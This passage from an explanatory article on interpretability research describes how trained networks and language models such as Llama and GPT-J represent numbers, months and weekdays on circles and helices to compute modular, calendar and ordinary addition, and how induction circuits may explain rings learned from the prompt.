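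so it lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. For 4 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), at an angle of 231.4 degrees. For 0 + 2, which has the same answer, it is at 51.4 degrees, exactly opposite. Doubling either angle and ignoring full turns gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The points nearest each such line form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza, and the network has to identify the right pair. It can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

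This method has a weakness that the clock doesn't have. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. More generally, the score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

so the signal gets weaker as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

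The two formulas suggest ways to tell the methods apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the logits respond to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The responses match if the network averages the vectors, but generally not if it multiplies them. *Distance irrelevance* is low if the logit of the right answer depends mainly on the difference between a and b, as it should under the pizza method. Zhong and colleagues also removed everything but the leading circles from the number vectors.

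| Measure | Ordinary attention | Constant attention | Pizza prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% | Close to 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 | Low |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% | Errors for nearly opposite numbers |

With only one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of its answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

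We therefore can't infer which algorithm a network uses from the presence of a circle. Some networks also solved the task without one, with their numbers arranged along a line or a more complicated curve. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular number vectors, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers.

### Are they really different algorithms?

Later work disputes whether the clock occurs at all. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined the input to each neuron in the first MLP, before the ReLU (the step that replaces negative values with zero). In every design they tried, this input was close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b:

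cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that can differ between neurons. No sum of this form can equal cos(w(a + b)), which the clock would need at this point.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues worked out which shapes such neurons can produce. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on the midpoint of the two circle points, as in the pizza method, and fill a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. The researchers then applied PCA to a "clock" network and a "pizza" network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance at a given frequency, and the points formed a disc.

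The shifts also tended to match in hundreds of newly trained networks, whether attention was ordinary or constant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They studied only modular addition, though, and the two designs still differed slightly. Zhong and colleagues' measures had also clearly separated the designs, so the networks may not be identical in every respect.

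This criticism leaves most of the work by Nanda and colleagues intact. The inputs are still on circles, the logits still follow cos(w(a + b − c)), and the ablations still show that the network needs those frequencies. The disagreement is about the step between inputs and logits, where Nanda and colleagues described most neurons' outputs with products of waves, while the newer studies describe the inputs to those neurons. Both can be right, because applying a ReLU to a sum of waves produces terms that behave like products.

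*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron used one frequency and that its output shift was twice its input shift. For example, in addition modulo 7, a neuron that responds most strongly when both inputs are 5 raises the logit of 3, because 5 + 5 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. Many such neurons with evenly spread shifts can cover all the sums.

McCracken and colleagues compare the overall strategy to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the network, each frequency favours a different set of answers, and the right answer is in every set. The frequencies needn't divide the modulus, so these sets are only approximate. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the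 modulus, and the researchers found this in their networks.

Researchers can also miss a circle by putting the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies multiplication modulo a prime, where networks had seemed to use every frequency. The pattern became simple when the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce each number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then return to 1. Multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this sequence, so a network can multiply by adding angles on a circle of six points.

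### How pretrained models add ordinary numbers

In ordinary addition, the last digit wraps around from 9 to 0 even though the sum itself does not, and pretrained models seem to use this. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

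The researchers broke down each layer's contribution to the logits into waves across the possible answers. They found strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as well as much slower ones. For 15 + 93, the slow waves raise the logits of answers near 108, and a wave of period 10 raises those of answers ending in 8. The slow waves only need to be accurate enough to rule out 98 and 118, the nearest other numbers ending in 8.

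Zhou and colleagues tested which waves the attention and MLP layers need by filtering waves out of their outputs. Removing the slow waves from attention, or the fast waves from the MLPs, didn't affect performance, although the model as a whole needed both. They conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out properties such as whether it is even. The MLPs contained strong fast waves even though they didn't need them, so finding a periodic pattern in a component doesn't show that the component needs it.

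The same network trained on addition from scratch showed no sign of the fast waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect accuracy on the test questions when it started with pretrained token vectors. The periods in those vectors may come from text statistics, but they clearly helped the network add. The filters don't explain how the model gets from the waves for 15 and 93 to those for 108.

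Larger models have a separate circle for each decimal digit. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For example, an answer of 633 instead of 833 is off by 200 but has only one wrong digit. They trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to read each digit separately. On numbers left out of the probes' training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Probes that treated the whole number as one position on a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

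To test causation, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should change the digit by five, so moving the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. A similar intervention on a straight-line representation of the number's value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

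The digit circles clearly affect the output, but they are far from fully explaining it. Levy and Geva suggest that Llama may also represent the number in other ways, or may pass on some information before layer 3. Also, adding zero only requires the model to reproduce the edited number, which is easier than combining two numbers.

The most detailed account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the representation of a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A simple helix is like a spring: the position along its length gives the size of the number, and the position around it gives, for example, the last digit. (Period 2 isn't really a circle, because whole numbers occupy only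 two points, one for even and one for odd.)

They fitted the activation for each number using nine quantities: the number's value, and a sine and cosine for each of four periods. They then patched in the fitted helix for a different first number and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer in GPT-J. The PCA and polynomial columns give the same measure for other simplified versions of the activation.

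| Task | Whole activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had most of the causal effect of the whole activation, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had none. Removing the helix directions hurt addition about as much as removing the entire activation. But PCA did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so the model probably uses something else as well for these tasks.

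Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and MLPs from layer 19 onwards turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts, with the others fixed at their average values. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helices, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance. The MLPs do more of the computation in GPT-J than in the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, where attention handled the fast waves.

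Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that the MLPs use to combine the two helices. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, a method they call a clock. Finding a helix for a + b doesn't confirm this, because the pizza method also ends with the sine and cosine of the sum. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models. How the MLPs combine the helices also matters for calendar tasks, because Llama-3.1-8B appears to reuse its number features for months and weekdays.

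Both pairs of researchers suggest that circles help because they tolerate noise. If a model stored 120 only as a length, a 1% error could turn it into 121. On a circle with ten positions, the same error would leave the digit unchanged.

### Counting characters in a line

A model can also compute on an open curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to track how many characters are already on the line.

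Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the token lengths and represents the running total as a position on a curve. Different features respond to different parts of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

A circle shows how twisting could help an attention head compare two quantities. Attention heads use inner products to choose what to attend to, and the inner product of two points on a unit circle is largest when they are at the same angle. If one point represents the current character count and the other the line width, they match when the line is full. Rotating the first point forward by five characters makes them match when five characters are left. The head doesn't have to turn either quantity into an ordinary number first.

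The model finally arranges its estimates at right angles to one another, so that a straight boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. For instance, if one axis gave the space left on the line and the other the length of the next word, the diagonal would separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account with causal interventions on the model. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the count. The illusions are a useful addition to the interventions because they require changing only the text, not editing activations.

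## Does a model count around the ring to answer "six months after August"?

Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to count around the ring of months. It appears to turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and turn 14 into February. The model still uses a ring to represent the starting month, and a ring for the answer appears a few layers after the sum. So far, the evidence for this explanation comes from detailed tests of one model.

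### How well the models count

The table gives three models' scores on calendar questions from Engels and colleagues, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". The researchers counted the day or month with the highest logit as the model's answer.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
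| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 is at chance despite its rings. The other two models can count, but their mistakes look quite different.

When Mistral was wrong, it usually answered one day or one month too early, as it did in 13 of its 18 weekday errors and 17 of its 19 month errors. Most of the weekday errors were on questions that added five or more days. It got all seven "seven days from" questions wrong, even though the answer is the starting day. An imprecise rotation could cause these near misses, but so could an addition that comes out one too low, or counting the starting day as the first.

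Llama 3 8B's weekday errors look less like miscounting. It answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of the 20, and even gave Tuesday as one day from Thursday. It answered only one of the seven questions about Friday correctly, the one whose answer is Tuesday. The model seems to have favoured certain days on this prompt, so its low score is weak evidence of how it counts.

### Moving the starting day

To test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the ring, Engels and colleagues changed the starting day and checked whether the answer followed. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and they want the model to treat Monday as Friday:

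1. They fit a circular probe to the five leading principal components of the activations at the weekday token.
2. They take the point for Friday on the ideal circle.
3. They convert that point back into an activation and put it in place of the one at "Monday". Everything outside the ring gets its average value over all the prompts.
4. They run the remaining layers and compare the logits of Wednesday (the old answer) and Sunday (the new one).

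In symbols, the new activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation, W extracts the five components, P is the probe, P⁺ is its pseudoinverse (which maps ring coordinates back to components), and c is the point for Friday.

This patch uses only Friday's place on the circle, not an activation from a prompt about Friday, so it can't bring in other information about Friday. Averaging the rest of the activation also removes other information about Monday that the model might otherwise use.

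The experiment included 294 such patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, the ring patch worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest alone, perhaps because the rest still contained traces of the original day. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token.

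Patching also worked in the plane of the ring that the researchers had found with a sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, these patches put the new answer's logit an average of 2.01 above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for a probe fitted to the prompts themselves. When the researchers used both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the one fitted to the prompts left the two answers about level, while the autoencoder probe still put the new answer 2.32 ahead. This links the ring in ordinary text to the one the model uses for these questions.

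The angle around the ring encodes the starting day, since it determined which day Mistral ranked highest when the researchers steered the model to points off the ring.

None of these experiments shows how the model adds the two days. If a patch changes August to September, the answer to "six months after August" should move from February to March. A model that rotates around the ring would produce this change, but so would one that reads the month from the ring, converts it to 9, and adds 6.

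Engels and colleagues suspected rotation because they also found a ring for the answer, at the last token of Mistral's weekday prompts in layer 25. An ordinary PCA plot didn't show this ring until they subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of steps could each explain separately. They suggested that late MLPs might produce it with the clock or pizza algorithm, but they didn't test this.

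### Two routes to February

On the ring of months, each month takes up 30 degrees. If January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240, and adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, which is February. In month numbers, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 lands on the same point as 2, so the position doesn't show that the count passed December.

A model that adds ordinary numbers would first compute 8 + 6 = 14. It could still use circles, but with periods suited to decimal numbers instead of months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through the same sum on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The table also includes a circle of period 20 and the ring of months for comparison.

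| Period | August (8) | Six steps | Sum | Position of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| 12 (ring of months) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The circles with periods 5, 10 and 20 separate 14 from 2, which the ring of months can't do. But the first three circles are not enough to answer the question, because together they give only the last digit, and 4, 14 and 24 correspond to April, February and December. To choose among these, the model also needs the tens digit, from a longer circle or some other representation.

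We can therefore distinguish the two routes by checking whether the model has 14 at some point before it has February.

### Trouble with passing December

If a model rotates around the ring, it should make errors as often on "four months after November" as on "four months after January". Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with counts of up to two full cycles.

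| Task | Counts within one cycle | Counts in the second cycle | Sum within the cycle | Sum past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns split the same questions by whether the starting position (Monday and January are 1) plus the number of steps goes past the end of the cycle. Llama is nearly perfect when it doesn't have to wrap around and much worse when it does. Wrapping around twice is harder still. For months, accuracy is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for larger sums.

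This is hard to reconcile with a pure rotation, but the errors depend a lot on the model and the wording. Of the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues asked, 78 pass December, and Llama 3 8B got 77 of those right. With the other wording, Llama-3.1-8B got only about 52 of the same 78 combinations right. When Feucht and colleagues instead asked when a pregnant woman would give birth, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy for counts of up to twelve months fell from 81% to 19%.

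The gap between days and months also varies by model. Llama 3 8B did much better on months, while Llama-3.1-8B did better on weekdays. We would need to look inside the model to find out whether wrap-around is hard because the model adds numbers or for some other reason, such as how rarely people write about counts that pass December.

Like Llama 3 8B, Llama-3.1-8B did worse on explicit modular sums than on calendar questions. This held even when both covered the same range.

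### Where the month and the number meet

Feucht and colleagues first looked for the place where the model combines "August" and "six". To change one without changing the other, they used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method keeps the language model fixed and trains a small set of directions in its activations until patching them changes the model's answer as a causal hypothesis predicts.

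For example, one hypothesis is that certain directions hold the starting month. Patching these from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, which is two months after October. If h_o is the original activation, h_c is the one from the other prompt, and the columns of R are the learned directions, the patched activation is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

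The activation has 4,096 dimensions. The researchers used 8 directions for months and weekdays, and 14 to 16 for hours and for ordinary addition. They learned a separate set of directions for each task, variable and layer. The clearest change came at the last token in layer 18. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy just before that layer's MLP for the two inputs, and just after it for the answer.

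| Task | Starting item (before) | Number of steps (before) | Answer (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

For addition, the first two columns refer to the two numbers, which were harder to change separately.

After the MLP, patches to the starting month largely stop working, with accuracy dropping by about 80 points, and patches to the answer work instead. This MLP therefore probably does a large part of the computation for both calendar questions and ordinary sums.

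The high percentages warrant some caution, because DAS searches for directions that make the patches succeed. The researchers tested it on pairs of prompts held out of training, but they drew all the pairs from questions that the model answers correctly. There are only about 188 such questions for months, so the test pairs must reuse many of the training questions.

They then used circular probes to look for a ring at the same place. The probes found the starting item's ring at its own token throughout the network. At the last token, they didn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer became patchable. If the MLP in layer 18 rotated a point around the ring of months, we would expect to find a ring there.

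This isn't conclusive, because the probes covered only the five leading principal components. They could have missed a ring with less variance, just as an ordinary PCA plot missed the answer's ring in Mistral. A test that doesn't depend on finding every possible ring would be better.

### Getting 14 out of a question about months

The best evidence comes from moving activations between two tasks. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "What month is six months after August?" and patched the answer directions from layer 18 into a prompt such as "3 + 5 =". To do this, they combined the directions they had learned for months with those for addition.

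If the model had already reduced the answer to February, the patched prompt might produce "2" or "February", and it should give the same result for any two questions with the same answer. If the model had computed an ordinary sum, the patched prompt should produce "14".

It produced 14. Questions with the same answer but different sums led to different numbers. For example, two questions with the answer September gave 9 and 21. The patch never raised the probability of a month's name.

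The patch also raised the probability of the expected number plus 100. When the expected number was 14, for example, 114 also became more likely, and sometimes more likely than 14. The patch gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases if both answers count. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to specify the hundreds digit when it counts months, so the patch leaves that digit unspecified.

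The same experiment helps to explain the wrap-around errors. Llama-3.1-8B gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching its activation into an addition prompt produces 30, the correct sum (October is month 10). The patch gave the correct sum for 63% of the questions the model had answered wrongly. So in many of these cases, the model did the addition correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

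The researchers also patched in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model should then convert 14 into February, whatever the question was. Patching at layer 18 produced the predicted item at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the patch worked about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. The model didn't output "14" itself, except in the hours task, where the answers are numbers.

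The search is a much less plausible explanation for the results of these patches than for the high DAS scores. The researchers learned the directions for months and addition separately, so the training did not reward a match between August plus six and 14.

Weekdays fit less well than months. Patching a weekday question into an addition prompt gave numbers that were consistently four too high, so a sum of 6 came out as 10. Feucht and colleagues therefore treated Monday as 5 when they patched from addition to weekdays. They chose this shift after seeing the results, so the weekday patches are weaker evidence than the month patches. In their steering experiment, a different numbering worked best, with Saturday as 0 and Monday as 2. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Weekdays may fit less well because, unlike months, they have no standard numbering.

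### Steering the sum

To find out how the model represents the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read the sum's Fourier feature for each period T from 1 to 150, using only ordinary additions. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from about layer 15 onwards. When they applied the probes to the calendar questions at layer 18, the sums again lay on circles with decimal periods.

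They then used the probes to change the sum. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, and changing it to 6 should turn the answer from July into June. For each period, they measure how far the current activation lies from the centre of that circle (its radius r), and move it to the angle of the new sum n′:

(sine, cosine) = αr × (sin(2πn′/T), cos(2πn′/T))

The researchers set α to 10, whereas a value of 1 would have kept the point at its usual distance from the centre. This moved the average probabilities to the intended answer in all four tasks, though results varied a lot between questions. Steering worked well on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

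This experiment pushed activations to ten times their normal radius, so it is less convincing than the patches between tasks, which used activations the model had produced itself. It shows that the circles can control the answer, but the model may depend on them less at their normal size. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

The probes also don't fully explain where the model represents the tens digit. For months and weekdays, the directions that carry the answer overlap substantially only with the probes for periods up to 10, which can't distinguish 4 from 14. But the model must represent the tens digit in some form, since patching a months question into an addition prompt yields 14.

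### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors lie largely within the answer directions. With a threshold they chose by eye, 28 neurons qualified for addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. Every neuron that qualified for months, weekdays or hours was also among the 28 for addition, except for one in the hours group.

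The researchers tested the 28 neurons by setting either those neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. The calendar results in the table are for counts within one cycle.

| Task | Intact | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in that MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

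Zeroing the 28 neurons did much more harm than zeroing the thousands of others, so the unusual state that zeroing can cause is unlikely to explain most of the damage. The 28 neurons also mattered for reworded questions. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on prompts like "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?"

Without these neurons, the model still does far better than guessing, so it must have some other way to answer many of the questions. The 28 neurons also don't account for everything the MLP does for addition. With only those neurons left, most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large, which suggests that the threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

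The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to a vector that points to 2, the last digit of 22. The other groups do the same on their own circles.

Neurons in Llama's MLPs compute two numbers from the residual stream and multiply them. In one neuron with period 5, one of these numbers is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds to step counts that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Multiplying them lets the neuron respond to the combination of starting hour and step count, as in six hours after 15:00, where the sum is 21.

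About 17 of the 28 neurons separate the two inputs in this way on calendar questions, while the others use both inputs in both numbers. This result comes closer to explaining how MLPs combine two helices, which researchers couldn't isolate in the earlier work on addition. The clock method also requires products of the two inputs, but the neurons' behaviour doesn't establish that Llama follows the whole method.

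As in the earlier work on addition, the short periods seem to make the answer more precise. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to the neighbours of the right answer, which have the wrong parity.

### What the ring contributes

The findings of Engels and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues are compatible, because they concern different stages of the same calculation. For "six months after August" in Llama-3.1-8B, the stages are probably these:

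| Stage | Where | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | "August" token, from early layers | A point on the ring of months |
| Inputs to the sum | Last token, before the MLP in layer 18 | August and six, in a form similar to 8 and 6 |
| Sum | Last token, after that MLP | 14 |
| Answer | Last token, layers 22 to 25 | A ring with February on it |

Changing the ring at the "August" token changes the first stage, and therefore all the later ones. A ring patch in early layers can therefore control the answer even if the model never rotates anything around the ring. The smooth steering between days at layer 28 acted after the last stage in the table, when the addition was already finished.

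The evidence for the second stage is less direct than for the third. The directions that encode the starting item for months, weekdays and hours overlap with those for ordinary addition far more than random directions would. Gould and colleagues also found that a last-digit probe trained on numbers works on most months, which supports the second stage too. But nobody has shown how the model converts August's position on the ring into a representation of 8.

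Even if the answer's ring plays no part in the addition, it could help the model choose a month once it has the sum, because it puts February near January and March. The ring could also be a by-product of preparing to output a month's name, since those names already form a ring in word statistics.

### Other models and other questions

The closest thing to a replication is *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026), which covers the first and last stages but not the sum. Haim and McNamee gave three models the 144 month questions from the earlier study. When they considered only the logits of the twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B got 95% right, Mistral 7B (version 0.3) 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

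To change January to February, the researchers subtracted January's average activation from February's and added the difference to the activation at the month's token. This worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, as did changing the number of steps. Changing the answer at the last token worked mainly in the last third. The switch from the earlier layers to the later ones was sharp in all three models, and the researchers found the same pattern with weekdays and clock times.

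This result is consistent with a process that uses the inputs early and the answer late, but it doesn't distinguish a rotation from an addition. The average activation for a month also contains more than the month's position on the ring, so the experiment isn't a further test of the ring.

Levy and Geva found digit circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the same two models in which the ring patch worked. The base-10 account requires this kind of number representation. It is still unknown whether the two models use the digit circles for calendar questions, because nobody seems to have patched between months and sums in these models.

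Mistral would be a particularly good model to try because it tends to answer one month early. For example, it gives April for four months from January. If patching that question into an addition prompt gave 4, the model would have added wrongly, whereas 5 would mean the error came from converting the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues also tested only questions that count forwards. "Five months before March" may need a different method, because 3 − 5 is −2 and the model would have to convert a negative number into October. They didn't test questions about distance either, such as how many months separate July and September.

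The largest gap in the account is how the model converts 14 to February. It could place each sum n at 30n degrees on the ring of months, which would automatically put 14 at February. But then 26 should be just as easy, and Llama-3.1-8B does much worse with sums above 24. It could instead have learned the month for each sum separately, with less practice on the larger sums. Its wrong answers for large sums are often off by the same number of months, which suggests that the conversion follows some rule that is only partly right. Feucht and colleagues leave this step for future work.

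## Does a model form a ring for an order it meets only in the prompt?

A model can form a ring for an order it meets only in the prompt if the prompt repeats that order often enough. Llama-3.1-8B arranges unrelated words in a ring after a few hundred tokens in which neighbours on that ring repeatedly appear side by side. Researchers invented the order, so this ring, unlike the ring of months, can't come from the training text. It may not come from reasoning either, because copying information from the previous word may be enough to turn the prompt's own word statistics into a ring.

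### Ten words in an invented order

In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged ten words, such as "apple", "fig" and "onion", in random order around a ring. The prompt lists randomly chosen pairs of neighbours, such as "apple" and "banana", but never describes the ring. The researchers also placed 16 words on a 4-by-4 grid and used a random walk as the prompt, moving repeatedly from the current word to a randomly chosen neighbour.

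The researchers averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and applied PCA. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten words formed a ring, which was clearer after 400 tokens than after 100. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, presumably because both are fruits. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides, as in the invented order. The researchers found similar results in Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and two Gemma 2 models.

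To measure how well the activations match the invented order, they use the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy adds up the squared distances between neighbours, so it falls as they move closer together. Dividing it by the same sum over all pairs of words removes the effect of overall scale. After this division, ten vectors at equal distances from one another score 0.22, and ten evenly spaced points on a circle score 0.04. The energy would also be zero if all the words shared one vector, but the plots show that they stayed apart.

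As the prompt got longer, the energy fell to its minimum, and shortly afterwards the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Accuracy here means the total probability the model gives to the current word's neighbours. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make predictions.

They also considered whether the model had memorised the pairs. If it knew a word's neighbours as soon as the word had appeared once, its accuracy after l examples with n words would be about 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l. On a ring of 50 words, Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve or a similar one that requires two appearances. It rose slowly at first and then much faster. This counts against perfect copying after one or two appearances, but not against copying that becomes more reliable with repetition.

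Park and colleagues also tested whether the ring affects the model's output. They changed the first two principal components of the current word's activation to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 77%. The geometry therefore affects the output, although the researchers call this analysis preliminary and the explanation incomplete.

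### When the new order contradicts the week

The days of the week already form a ring, so Park and colleagues shuffled them into a new ring and again listed pairs of neighbours in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B at first predicted the usual neighbours, but it soon did so much less and switched to the new ones as the examples accumulated.

The activations changed less than the answers. In layer 21, the usual weekday ring still occupied the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so the model's answers did not follow the most prominent ring.

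The energy for the new order fell in components 3 and 4 as the prompt got longer, so the prompt must have had some effect. But word statistics may explain part of the result. They should already give the weekdays a second, smaller circle, which runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. A shuffled order close to this one could look like a new ring in these two components even without the prompt.

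### Copying as a simpler explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) offers a simpler account of the accuracy and the geometry. An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each word to the next position, so if "apple bird" occurs early in the prompt, the position of "bird" records that "apple" came before it. When "apple" occurs again, an induction head attends to positions with that record and raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

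On a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying one of those words always gives a valid answer. After a long enough walk, each neighbour has followed "apple" at least once, and the model can divide the probability among them without representing the grid as a whole.

The author reproduced the grid experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, with walks of 1,400 tokens. He ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on repeated random text, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero.

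| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

Both kinds of head matter for accuracy, but they affect the geometry differently. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, the grid of words in the PCA plot broke up. The words still formed a grid without the top 32 induction heads, so the model can keep the geometry and still lose much of its ability to name a neighbour.

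Previous-token heads could produce the geometry by mixing each word's activation with that of the word before it. On a random walk, the word before is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the activation for "apple" would then contain "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours, which brings neighbouring words closer together. To test this, the author gave each of the 16 words a random vector e_i with 4,096 numbers and mixed them once:

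new e_i = e_i + the average of e_j over the neighbours j of word i

PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it.

The ICLR Blogposts article covers only the grid, but the same calculation gives a ring. Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. After mixing on a ring of ten words, and in units of the original squared length, the inner product of a word's vector with itself is about 1.5. It is 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two places apart and zero for words further apart. These values depend only on distance around the ring, so PCA produces a circle, as it does for the months. The circle accounts for about 60% of the variance. In the ring prompts with separate pairs, only the second word of a pair follows a neighbour. This weakens the mixing, but on the same assumptions the circle would still account for about 44%.

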